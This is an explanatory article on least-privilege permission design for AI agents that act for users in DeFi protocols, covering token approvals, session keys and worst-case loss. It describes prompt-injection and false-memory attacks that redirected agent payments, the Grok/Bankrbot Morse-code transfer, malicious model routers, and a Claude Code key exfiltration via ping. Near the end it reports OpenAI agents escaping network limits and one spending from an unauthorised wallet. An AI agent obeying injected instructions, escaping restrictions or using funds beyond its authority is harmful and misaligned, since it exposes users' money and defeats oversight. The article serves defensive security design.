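# Least-privilege permissions for AI agents that act for users across DeFi protocols

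## Wallets, DeFi protocols and the principle of least privilege

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of financial services, mainly exchange, lending and borrowing, that run as programs on a public blockchain without a bank or broker. Each program is a smart contract, and a set of smart contracts that together provide one service is a protocol. Some users now delegate their dealings with these protocols to an AI agent, which is software that uses a language model to propose or send blockchain transactions. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a review of such agents, gives the example of one that spreads a user's assets across several lending platforms to raise the return while keeping fees low.

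An AI agent needs some authority over a user's money to act for them across DeFi protocols. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should hold only the authority its task requires, and only for as long as the task requires it. How closely a DeFi agent can follow this principle depends on the user's type of account and the exact steps of the task.

### Accounts, keys and final transactions

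Ethereum, the blockchain where most of the relevant standards began, has two types of account. According to the project's documentation page *Ethereum accounts*, anyone who has the private key of an externally owned account controls that account. A contract account has no private key. Its code determines what it does, and it acts only when a transaction reaches it. A wallet is the application a person uses to operate either type of account.

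An ordinary private key gives full control of its account. Before the network accepts a transaction from an externally owned account, it checks that the signature matches the account, that the transaction's serial number is the next one due, and that the account holds enough ether for the fee and any amount sent. It doesn't check the transaction's purpose, so the owner cannot make a key that works for only one token or expires on a set date. Nor can the owner replace a leaked key, because the account's address derives from it. The only remedy is to move everything to a new account before someone steals it. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, observes that when an agent has this kind of signing power, the whole permission boundary depends on a single secret.

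A smart account is a contract account that serves as a user's wallet, and its code can check rules before it acts. Under ERC-4337, the most influential standard for smart accounts, the agent signs a description of the action it proposes. A node called a bundler packs that description into an ordinary transaction and sends it to a shared contract called EntryPoint. EntryPoint runs the account's validation code, and the action goes ahead only if validation succeeds. That code can accept a session key, which is a temporary signing key valid only for certain actions and until a set time.

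A newer mechanism, EIP-7702, lets an externally owned account use contract code, which gives it many of the same abilities. However, the account's original private key still has full control and can change or remove the code, so the code's rules constrain an agent only if it holds a more limited key and not the original.

All this matters more because mistakes are hard to undo. If a transaction fails because a contract's conditions do not hold, Ethereum reverts its changes and the sender loses only the fee. A successful transaction has no such protection. Algithami explains that nobody can roll back a finalised transaction without breaking the assumptions on which the network's agreement rests. The recipient could return the money in a new transaction, but a thief will not do so. Some tokens have a partial remedy. For example, Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, can freeze USDC at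 a given address, but this helps only if Circle acts before the thief swaps the tokens for something else.

### Moving USDC from one protocol to another

Suppose a user has 10,000 USDC earning 3% a year in Aave, a lending protocol where depositors supply tokens to a pool and borrowers draw on it against collateral worth more than the loan. A second protocol offers 5%, so moving the money would earn about 200 USDC more a year. The second protocol is a vault built to ERC-4626, a standard for contracts that take deposits of one token and issue shares in return.

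The agent first reads the two rates, which requires no authority because the data are public. The user's account then has to make three contract calls, which are messages that each name one function of a contract and supply its inputs.

| Call | Contract that receives it | What happens | Authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| withdraw (USDC, 10,000, recipient) | Aave's pool | Aave cancels the user's deposit receipts and sends 10,000 USDC to the recipient | The account owns the deposit receipts |
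| approve (vault, 10,000) | The USDC token contract | The contract records that the vault may take up to 10,000 USDC from the account | The account owns the USDC |
| deposit (10,000, receiver) | The vault | The vault takes 10,000 USDC from the account and issues shares to the receiver | The allowance that the approve call created |

The approve call is needed because a token balance is an entry in the token contract's ledger, which the vault cannot change by itself. A token approval gives another address standing permission to take one type of token from an account, up to a set amount called the allowance. The deposit uses up an allowance of exactly 10,000, but a larger allowance leaves a remainder that the vault can draw on later. Applications often ask for an unlimited allowance.

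The account must also call approve before deposit, because otherwise the vault has no allowance to draw on and the deposit reverts. An ordinary externally owned account sends the three calls as separate transactions, so if the deposit fails, the USDC sits idle in the account and the vault's approval stays open. A smart account can group the calls so that they all succeed or all revert.

Aave does not require the recipient of a withdrawal to be the account that made the deposit, and ERC-4626 does not require the receiver of the shares to be the account that paid for them. An agent permitted to call only these functions could still give away the full 10,000 USDC by changing one address in the inputs.

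These details are hard to see in what the account signs. Instructions to a contract are sent as calldata, a string of bytes. Solidity's *Contract ABI Specification*, which sets out the encoding that most Ethereum contracts use, defines the first four bytes as the function selector, which identifies the function and is taken from a hash of its name and input types. The inputs follow. A guide by the infrastructure company QuickNode shows the calldata of a real transfer of DAI, another dollar token. The calldata starts with a9059cbb, the selector for "transfer", followed by the recipient's address, padded with zeros, and the hexadecimal number 11c9a62d04ed0c80000. DAI counts in units of 10⁻¹⁸, so that number stands for 5,250 DAI. The encoding carries no labels, so software that displays or restricts a call needs the function's definition to tell an amount from an address.

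### Saltzer and Schroeder's principles

The principle of least privilege is much older than blockchains. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges necessary to complete the job. Their main reason was that an accident or error in a program can then harm only what the program can access. They also noted that there are fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

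To move the USDC, the agent needs permission to make three calls with one sum over a few minutes. The private key of an externally owned account lets it use every token in the account with any protocol, indefinitely. None of this extra authority helps the agent earn the additional 200 USDC a year.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults also applies directly to wallets. It means that access is denied by default and the designer lists what to permit rather than what to forbid. They reasoned that if the designer leaves a legitimate action off a list of permitted actions, it fails and the user soon complains, whereas an omission from a list of forbidden actions leaves a hole that may go unnoticed. This argument is stronger in DeFi, where anyone can evade a list of known bad contracts by publishing a new one at a new address.

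Separation of privilege means requiring two keys instead of one, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to authorize an action. An agent and its user might each hold one of the two keys needed to sign a transaction. This helps only if the two approvals are independent. If the user approves whatever summary the agent writes, an attacker who deceives the agent gets both signatures.

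The 1975 principle does not include a method for finding the smallest set of permissions. For a fixed program, someone can read the code and list what it accesses. But a user who asks an agent for "the best safe rate" has not specified which vault the agent will need to access, so permissions granted beforehand will probably be too broad or too narrow.

### The confused deputy and capabilities

Too much authority is dangerous even in a program that isn't malicious. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory called SYSX, so the staff had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same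 directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler had stayed within its permissions, and nobody had stolen a password. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and could not specify which one applied to a given write. Checking file names inside the compiler would not have solved this, because some users had a legitimate reason to send output to SYSX and every new sensitive file would have needed another check. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, then found applications that needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands"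 and "ors".

Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may use the object named in it. The compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would give it a second ticket for the file they chose. Someone with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it, so the trick fails and the compiler doesn't need to check file names.

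DeFi has something like both arrangements. A token approval is an entry in a list, kept by the token contract, of who may take what. A delegation is closer to a ticket that another account, the delegate, presents to make a smart account act within stated limits. *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024), a draft Ethereum standard for delegation, uses Hardy's term "capabilities" for what is delegated.

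A language model is a harder case than a compiler. The compiler's code wrote statistics in one place and debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach the right permission to each. A model receives the user's request and the text of a web page as one stream, so an attacker can plant text that the model treats as an instruction (prompt injection). David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises assuming that an attacker may get direct use of any tool the model can call, and constraining those tools with conventional code. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, likewise expect defences inside the model to prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure.

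Giving the agent a grant instead of a key is not enough, because the grant also has to be narrow. An attacker can still persuade an agent to misuse a grant that lets it send 500 USDC to any address. If the grant allows payments only to the user's own account, the attacker gets nothing from that call.

### Four dimensions of scope

A permission grant can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. Four respects matter for DeFi agents: which actions the grant permits, how much value it covers, how long it lasts, and who may use it or pass it on.

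An action includes the contract called, the function and its inputs. Algithami warns that listing permitted contracts without listing permitted functions can allow calls that nobody anticipated. For example, Aave's pool has its borrow and withdraw functions at the same address, so an agent with permission to call the pool can also borrow against the user's deposits. Restricting the inputs matters just as much, as the recipient address in the USDC example shows.

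Limits on value and time work best together. With a cap of 100 USDC per transaction but no limit on the number of transactions, an agent can spend 10,000 USDC in a hundred transactions. A cap of 100 USDC a day is better, but without an expiry date the agent can still spend 10,000 USDC in a hundred days. For some tasks, a cap is of little use. Moving the whole 10,000 USDC from Aave to the vault at once requires a cap of at least that amount, so nearly all of the protection must come from restricting where the money can end up.

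Who may use a grant is easy to overlook. MetaMask's *Delegation*, part of the wallet company's smart accounts documentation, describes "open" delegations, which name no delegate, so any account can use them. If Alice issues one for 100 USDC, anyone who obtains a copy can spend the money. Delegates can also pass authority along. If Alice lets Bob spend 100 USDC, Bob can let Carol spend 50 of it. In MetaMask's design, each further grant inherits every restriction of the one before and can only add more, so Carol can never receive more authority than Bob had. Under the same rule, a user's main agent could give a helper agent a small part of its authority, though each additional holder is another party that someone could mislead.

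### Agents that advise, propose or execute

How much authority an agent needs depends on what the user delegates to it. An agent that only advises has no signing power, so it cannot move funds. It might report that a vault pays 5%, and the user would then make any transactions by hand. Its advice can still cost the user money if a false price or a planted warning leads to a bad decision.

Other agents prepare transactions and leave the user to sign them. For the USDC move, the agent would assemble the three calls, run them on a copy of the blockchain's current state, and show the user which balances and approvals would change. Algithami regards the user's understanding of this preview as the last defence, and a weak one when the preview is long or technical or the market is moving fast. The agent has no authority of its own, but a harmful approval takes full effect once the user signs it,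 even if the agent proposed it.

An agent that executes transactions alone needs a key it can use without a person's approval. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents in commerce, grades autonomy from Level 0 to Level 3. At Level 0, the agent only gives advice. At Level 1, it carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At Level 2, it can make a broad range of transactions within a policy, the set of rules for which transactions may go ahead, and people review its work from time to time. At Level 3, it manages a whole portfolio, and people set only goals and constraints. The paper's example of full autonomy is OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which the model either controls private keys directly or has delegated signing authority.

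Those two arrangements differ greatly in what they put at risk, but a scale of autonomy does not separate them. Neither does the classification by Romandini and colleagues, which sorts agents by whether the user gives them a question, an instruction or a goal. An agent that only follows the instruction "swap 1 ETH for USDC" may hold the private key to the entire account, while one that pursues a goal for months may have a session key that permits only three functions and one recipient.

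## How broad permissions increase what an attacker can take

An agent's worst-case loss is the most an attacker who controlled all its actions could take under its current permissions. Let V be the value of the user's assets now and V(a) their value after a sequence of actions a. The worst-case loss is the largest V − V(a) across all sequences the permissions allow. A language model that resists manipulation makes an attack less likely to succeed and may refuse part of what an attacker wants, but it doesn't change the worst-case loss, because the account still permits the same actions.

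Suppose the user in the USDC example also keeps other tokens worth 20,000 USDC in the same account, for a total of 30,000.

| What the agent holds | Worst-case loss (USDC) | How the attacker would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The account's private key | 30,000 | Transfer everything |
| A session key for the three calls, with the inputs left open | 10,000 | Withdraw from Aave to the attacker's own address |
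| The same session key, with a total cap of 1,000 USDC a day and expiry after three days | 3,000 | Withdraw 1,000 on each day |
| The same session key without the cap, but with the vault and every recipient fixed | Transaction fees | Make the user's own move at a bad moment |

The last row assumes that the vault works as intended. If the vault is fraudulent or has a flaw, the user can lose all 10,000 USDC even if no one attacks the agent.

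If an attacker gains control with probability p, the average loss is at most p times the worst-case loss. If the agent holds the private key and p is 1% a month, that is at most 300 USDC a month. Either a model ten times as hard to fool or the permissions in the third row would reduce this to 30 USDC. However, a successful attack could still take up to 30,000 USDC with the better model, compared with 3,000 USDC under the narrower permissions. The user can also calculate the worst-case loss from balances and grants, while nobody knows p for attacks that haven't been invented yet.

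An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Against a model ten times as resistant, the attacker needs about a thousand attempts for the same chance, which is a small obstacle when each attempt is a free social media post. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one phrasing probably resists similar ones, but attackers also learn from their failures.

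### Instructions in what the agent reads

The easiest way for an attacker to trigger a transaction is through text the agent reads. The attacker can write to the agent, which is direct prompt injection, or put the instruction in something the agent will fetch, such as a web page, a social media reply or blockchain data, which is indirect prompt injection. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, points out that a planted document can redirect an agent's tool calls without touching an authentication boundary. The agent can therefore log in and sign a transaction correctly but still send the money to the wrong person.

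Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, showed that an attacker could take funds from an agent built on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS agents together managed more than $25 million at the time. The researchers gave one agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet and told it to post and engage with replies. They then wrote a reply asking it to transfer 0.001 ETH to "my other account", followed by an address they controlled. The agent made the transfer on Sepolia, a test network where ether has no real value, and later did the same with real ether on Ethereum's main network.

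ElizaOS never gave the model access to the private key, so the model couldn't reveal it. But the model could still call the wallet plugin to send funds, and the plugin had no safeguard that stopped the transfer.

This agent's job was to post and reply, so it didn't need permission to send ether. Removing that permission would have prevented the loss without limiting the agent's work. A cap of 0.001 ETH per transfer would not have helped, because the attacker asked for exactly that amount and could have asked again. Patlan and colleagues object that many people want agents for trading and payments, and a wallet that can only receive funds is of little use to them. They instead changed the prompt, putting tags around text from X and instructing the model to treat everything inside the tags as untrusted data, which stopped this attack.

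### False memories

The tags failed when the researchers attacked the agent's memory. ElizaOS stores conversation history from all its users and platforms in a database and feeds it back to the model as context. The researchers posted a Discord message that contained an invented exchange, formatted like ElizaOS's own records, and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When someone later made an ordinary transfer request on X, the agent sent the test ether to the researchers' address.

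The researchers also changed stored memory directly, by inserting an instruction into the database of an agent that handles transfers on the Cosmos network. The instruction was to replace the recipient of all future transfers. When a user then made a valid request, again on a test network, the agent paid the attacker's address instead of the one the user had given. This attack requires access to the database, which is harder to get than a Discord account, but many ElizaOS agents keep their memory with outside hosting services.

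Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated blockchain tasks, to measure how often such attacks work. It has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking the price of ETH and then placing an order, and 564 malicious insertions meant to change what the agent does. They tested four models, placing the same malicious text either in retrieved data or in retrieved memory. Against the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, text in retrieved data almost never worked, but text in memory worked 55.1% of the time. Warnings in the system prompt helped much more against the data attacks than against the memory attacks. The researchers suggest that a model treats its own history as trustworthy, so a false record there can work without suspicious wording. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates probably don't hold for current ones.

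A limit outside the model applies regardless of why the agent makes a request. A fixed list of recipients would have stopped the diverted transfers on both networks, as long as the attacker's address was not on it, but it would not stop every attack in CrAIBench. One insertion is an instruction to buy a token called PHISH instead of ETH, with the user's security policy given as the reason. The purchased tokens arrive in the user's own account, so a recipient list would allow the trade. To block it, the user needs a list of permitted tokens or a minimum value for the tokens received. Another insertion changes a vote in a decentralised organisation, which a spending cap would not prevent.

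Patlan and colleagues note that recipient lists are impractical for people who often pay new addresses, and that an attacker may be able to alter the list itself. The risk of tampering is a reason to keep the list where the agent cannot write to it. The inconvenience mostly affects agents that make payments. An agent that only moves one user's deposits between protocols rarely needs a new recipient, because the money should always end up in the user's account.

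### Tools and model routers

An agent acts through tools, which are functions that someone has written for the model to call. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how one malicious entry in a shared plugin registry can reach every agent that installs community plugins automatically. A malicious price tool could report a false rate to the model. A malicious tool that runs in the same process as the wallet might copy the wallet's key.

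In a small pilot reported in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), attacks using malicious instructions in tool results succeeded in about 16 of 108 runs under the standard arrangement, and in none when the software exposed only about 2.4 tools for each task. The tools the attacker needed were usually missing, though the model was no harder to fool.

The pilot had only six tasks. This approach also needs something to choose which tools to expose, and the pilot showed that a language model in that role was easy to manipulate. When an attacker's tool had a description saying to select it for every task, the model exposed it in all 39 tasks. A model's choice of tools therefore can't replace a permission check.

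Many developers also connect an agent to its model through a router, a service that forwards requests to one of several model providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the usual reasons, including lower cost, easier key management and a fallback when a provider fails. The router can read and change every message that passes through it. If the model answers with a payment to the correct address, a malicious router can substitute another address before the answer reaches the agent.

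Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) examined 28 paid routers and 400 free ones in *Your Agent Is Mine*. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed description of the study, they opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it. They executed every returned tool call in an isolated environment and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also exposed bait credentials to the routers.

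Nine routers, one of them paid, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen used the planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and one drained ether from a wallet holding less than $50 after the wallet's private key passed through the router. A short trial would have missed some of the attacks, because one router behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Another attacked only when the agent was running commands without approval on Rust or Go projects.

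Even a router run by an honest operator can pass traffic to one run by a dishonest operator. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other people's routing services began sending traffic through them. The decoys carried 440 sessions of coding agents, and in 401 of those the agent ran tool calls without asking for approval. The developers had chosen only the first router in the chain and couldn't see the rest.

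A much larger loss has also been linked to this study. In a post reproduced by Frances (2026) on the news site Coinspeaker, Shou says that a router drained a client's $500,000 wallet. The paper's abstract mentions only the researchers' own key, so the larger figure rests on Shou's post.

A more robust model does not protect against this, since the router changes the answer after the model produces it. The researchers tested a filter on the agent's side that blocked downloads from unlisted domains and installations of unlisted packages. It caught every malicious command in their synthetic tests and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But when they simulated an attacker who knew about the filter and hid the malicious code behind a permitted domain or a local script, the filter failed every time. A smart account that checks the recipient would still reject a substituted address, because it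 checks after the router has made its changes.

For the drained wallet, a recipient check in the agent's software would have achieved nothing, because the thief had the key.

### Leaked keys

Someone who has an agent's key can sign transactions on their own computer without following any rule in the agent's prompt or software, including a rule that the user must approve each payment.

In February 2026, the key of an agent named Owockibot leaked, and the loss was only about $2,100 because the wallet held so little. A small balance is nearly the only limit on what an attacker can take from an externally owned account. That limit is fragile because the same leak could have cost a hundred times as much if the wallet had held $210,000, and any money that arrives after a leak is also at risk.

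A daily cap in the agent's own code would not have reduced the Owockibot loss. A session key that a smart account accepts only for payments to listed recipients would have prevented the thief from taking anything, whatever the balance. This restriction matters for DeFi because keeping the balance small is often impossible. An agent that manages a 10,000 USDC deposit needs some authority over the full amount.

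### The Bankr losses of May 2026

Bankr is a trading service that takes orders in ordinary language, including posts on X that tag its agent, Bankrbot. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including that of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Two separate incidents happened in May 2026, and some coverage treats them as one.

On 4 May, Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to an attacker. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), the attacker posted an order to send the tokens in Morse code, and Grok translated it in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot. Whoever controls an X account controls its Bankr wallet, and Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as a valid command. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts the value at roughly $150,000 and the AI Incident Database's *Incident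 1556* at about $200,000, while the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) gives a range between those figures. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that about 80% of the funds came back.

In this route, one agent takes another's output as a command. *When Agents Handle Secrets* observes that when agents pass work along, the user's intent exists only as text, which any agent along the way can misread or silently change. In this case no user intent existed, because nobody at xAI had asked for a transfer.

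A membership token in Grok's wallet also helped the attacker by giving the wallet wider transfer privileges. BeInCrypto reports that the attacker sent the token as a gift, while CryptoSlate says only that the attacker identified it in the wallet beforehand. If it was a gift, an outsider could expand the wallet's permissions without asking its owner, so any estimate of worst-case loss has to include every permission that someone else can activate.

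The attack did not require Grok's private key, so storing the key more safely would not have prevented it. A list of permitted recipients would have blocked the transfer, as would an existing Bankr setting that turns off orders from X replies. A limit of $1,000 a day would have kept the loss to about $1,000 if someone had noticed on the first day. Grok's wallet had no apparent reason to pay anyone, so the narrowest option was to give it no transfer authority.

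According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored replies from Grok, but the developers did not carry that block into a rewritten version. The block covered only Grok, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised against listing what is forbidden and allowing everything else. Even with the block in place, the attacker could have used another chatbot that had a funded wallet and would translate Morse code.

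On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 of its wallets. It halted transactions and promised to reimburse the victims. The Merkle (2026) estimates the losses at at least $170,000. Bitcoinist (2026) says that the total was unconfirmed and that three addresses linked to the attacker held $440,000. Some of that money may have come from elsewhere.

The cause is also disputed. Yu Xian, founder of the blockchain security company SlowMist, said that the attacker appeared to have exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot. But his post, which The Merkle reproduces, attributes this explanation to a reply by Bankrbot itself, and a language model's account of its own failure is weak evidence. One of the victims, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, said there was no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account, which Bitcoinist takes as a hint that the attacker obtained private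 keys some other way. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets and create new ones with a fresh recovery phrase on a clean device, which fits that possibility. The Merkle also describes Morse code as part of this breach, apparently borrowing the detail from the transfer on 4 May.

If the attacker sent commands through Grok, turning off commands from X would have helped, as would a list of approved recipients in Bankr's software. Neither would have helped if the attacker had the private keys, because a thief with a key can bypass Bankr. A list of approved recipients that a smart account enforces on the agent's key would have limited the loss in both cases, as long as the key that can change the list stayed safe.

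### What each added protocol contributes

An agent that works across several protocols reads more material that outsiders can influence, because each protocol has its own web pages, token names, forum posts and price data. If each of five sources independently has a 1% chance per month of carrying a successful prompt injection, the chance that at least one does in a given month is 4.9%. Some of this material can mislead an agent without containing any instruction. Patlan and colleagues describe an attacker who uses many fake accounts to praise a token, waits for agents that trade on public sentiment to push up the price, and then sells.

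Giving an agent access to more protocols exposes the user to flaws in more contracts. A flaw in a protocol can cost the user whatever the agent has deposited there, and an open allowance can expose tokens still in the user's account. Splitting 10,000 USDC equally among four lending protocols reduces the deposit at risk in each to 2,500 USDC, but the user would then lose money if any of the four failed.

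Finally, each protocol adds ways to move value, and permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a user has 10,000 USDC in Aave and none in their account. If an attacker can only withdraw from Aave to the user's account, the user risks losing little more than interest and fees. If the attacker can only exchange the account's USDC for any other token, nothing is at risk while the account has no USDC. With both permissions, the attacker can withdraw all 10,000 USDC and exchange it for a worthless token that the attacker created.

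Forbidding withdrawals would not fully solve this if the agent can borrow. Suppose Aave lends up to 75% of the value of the user's deposit. The attacker could borrow 7,500 USDC against the deposit and exchange that instead. The deposit would still be in Aave, but the user would owe 7,500 USDC against it.

The user therefore has to calculate the worst-case loss for all of an agent's permissions together. A user who reviewed each protocol's permissions only when adding that protocol would approve both the withdrawal and the exchange. The number of combinations to check also grows quickly. Three permissions form three pairs and ten form 45, and some attacks need a sequence of more than two.

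### Whether to trust the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and other institutions, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program. The model can plan and propose actions, but separate software called a reference monitor checks every action against an explicit policy and permits or rejects it. The goal is to prevent forbidden actions whether they result from an injected instruction, a mistake or a misaligned model.

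The paper's case against relying on the model is partly historical. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resistant to manipulated inputs, and attackers repeatedly got past the defences. The paper argues that language models show the same pattern. It also points out that natural-language instructions are ambiguous, and that a model's behaviour can vary between runs or change with small differences in the input. A user who relies on the model alone therefore has no fixed rule to inspect.

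One paper examined eleven real attacks on agents and found that at least six involved a breach of least privilege. In one, an attacker hid instructions in a file that the coding agent Claude Code was reading. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its list of permitted commands included ping, which tests a network connection. The agent read secret keys from a file and sent them out inside the address it gave to ping. A DeFi permission that doesn't restrict the recipient has the same gap, because an attacker who manipulates the agent can choose where the funds go.

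Patlan and colleagues are more optimistic about models. They want developers to train "fiduciarily responsible" models that understand their duties when handling money, as an auditor or financial officer would, and they regard asking the user to confirm payments as a last resort. In support, they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on about 5,200 examples, including 2,199 blockchain queries to which they added false memories. The success rate of 121 memory attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

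That is a large improvement, and newer models may do better. However, the tests used short, single-step tasks and a fixed set of attacks similar to those in the training data. Attackers who face the retrained model will try different attacks, and each of the two that still succeeded in the tests could have taken everything in a wallet with unlimited permissions. Training also doesn't protect against a router that rewrites the model's answer or a thief who has the key.

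Better models matter most for preventing harmful actions that the permissions have to allow. An agent with authority to trade 5,000 USDC a day in approved tokens can still buy at a terrible price because of a false rumour, and a list of approved recipients would not stop the trade. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences in the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, that external controls take effort and make agents slower and less useful, and that nobody can yet verify that a formal policy captures what a user meant in ordinary language. It still argues that security should not depend on the model alone. This seems right for a wallet, because the user can set permissions on the assumption that the model will fail and still benefit whenever it works correctly.

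External limits also have the advantage that removing a permitted action can only make them stricter. If a policy forbids transfers to strangers, those transfers stay forbidden when the designer also forbids borrowing. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, since a change that helps it resist one attack may make it more vulnerable to another.

Some critics doubt that any outside limit will hold a sufficiently capable model. They can point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and tests with some safeguards switched off, escaped their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents could not connect to the internet directly, so they made a shared service for downloading software packages send requests for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the principles had not been fully applied,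 because the service gave the agents more access than they needed and the controls didn't cover its outgoing requests. In October 2026 OpenAI also reported that one of its models had paid fees from a test wallet that nobody had authorised it to use, as Grigera Naón (2026) describes in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*. Narrowing an agent's permissions does not limit authority that it finds elsewhere, such as access to that wallet.

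## Token approvals that outlast the task

In the earlier example, the user's account approves the vault to take 10,000 USDC. The agent is not a party to that approval, so deleting the agent's key or letting its session key expire does not revoke it.

### How approve and transferFrom work

Most tokens on Ethereum follow the interface that Vogelsteller and Buterin set out in *ERC-20* (2015). Besides balances, the token contract records allowances, with one entry for each pair of owner and spender (the address that may take the owner's tokens). Simplified code in *Approve Once, Regret Forever* (Ruaro, Gritti and colleagues, 2025) has three steps:

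1. The owner's account calls approve with a spender and an amount. The contract writes the amount into the allowance entry, replacing the old figure. No tokens move.
2. The spender later calls transferFrom with an owner, a recipient and an amount. The contract checks that the spender's allowance and the owner's balance both cover the amount.
3. If they do, the contract subtracts the amount from both and adds it to the recipient's balance.

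The spender chooses the recipient, and the approval has no expiry date. The user therefore relies on the spender's code to take tokens only for the agreed purpose.

Ruaro and colleagues illustrate the risk of leftover approvals with an imaginary lending contract. Alice approves it to take 100 tokens but lends only 10. The contract has a function that forwards any instruction to any other contract, and by mistake anyone can call it. Eve uses it to make the lending contract call transferFrom with Alice as the owner and herself as the recipient, and takes the other 90 tokens. The token contract allows the transfer because the call comes from an approved spender and stays within the allowance. This is a confused deputy attack, like the one on Hardy's compiler.

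### Why applications ask for unlimited allowances

With exact allowances, every new deposit needs another approval and another fee. Applications avoid this by requesting a single allowance of 2²⁵⁶ − 1, the largest a token contract can store. Some tokens never reduce an allowance of that size, and in the others no realistic amount of spending would use it up.

The saving can be estimated in gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026) gives an exact gas formula for the approve function of one token contract, which represents shares in trading pools on the exchange Uniswap. By that formula, a first approval uses about 46,000 gas, of which 21,000 is the fixed charge for any transaction, 22,100 is for writing a new entry, and the rest covers the input data and running the code.

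Suppose gas costs 1 gwei (a billionth of an ether) and ether is worth $3,000. One approval then costs about $0.14, and an agent that deposits weekly would spend about $7 a year on the 51 extra approvals it needs without an unlimited allowance. At 50 gwei, those approvals would cost about $350, which makes an unlimited allowance much easier to defend. Unlimited allowances also spare a person an extra click, but that matters less when software makes the calls.

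### Allowances after the agent stops

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish*, define the amount at risk from one spender as the smaller of the allowance and the owner's balance. With an unlimited allowance, this is the whole balance. If the agent deposits all the user's USDC and the user then retires the agent, the amount at risk in the account is zero. If 4,000 USDC of salary arrives a year later, the amount at risk rises to 4,000 USDC, although the user has signed nothing new.

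An attacker can also create such an allowance on purpose. If an agent's session key may call approve with any spender, an attacker who manipulates the agent even an hour before the key expires can have it approve the attacker's own address, then wait for money to arrive. The allowance remains after the key expires, so a policy also has to restrict which spenders the agent may approve.

Old approvals to legitimate protocols can also become dangerous. BarnBridge, a DeFi protocol that lent out users' tokens on other platforms, wound down in 2023, but its contracts and many users' approvals remained. Revoke.cash's *BarnBridge Governance Attack* describes how an attacker exploited them in July 2026. Few people still held voting rights in the abandoned project, so about $600 worth of governance tokens was enough to pass a proposal disguised as a routine upgrade. The proposal gave the attacker control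 of the contracts, which then drained about $777,000 in USDC from wallets with leftover approvals. BlockSec's *~$1.35M Lost* (2026) puts the loss at about $776,000 and attributes it to governance that was deprecated but still active. Having an agent check BarnBridge's code before approving it would not have prevented this, because the attacker changed the code's behaviour years later.

An approval can also be dangerous almost immediately. Matcha Meta is a trading app that compares prices across several services, including SwapNet. By default, Matcha sent approvals through an intermediary contract that let a service use them for only one trade. Users could turn this off and approve SwapNet directly. According to Matcha Meta's *SwapNet Incident Post Mortem*, an attacker exploited SwapNet's contracts in January 2026 and took $13.43 million from 18 users, about $13.34 million of it from one person.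 The theft began on the Base network 12 blocks, or about 24 seconds, after that large balance became exposed. Matcha Meta thinks the attacker was probably waiting for a big enough target.

Users who had approved SwapNet for an exact amount but had not yet used the approval were also at risk. An agent that sends the approval and the trade separately exposes the user to the same risk whenever the trade fails, because the approval remains unused.

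### How common the problem is

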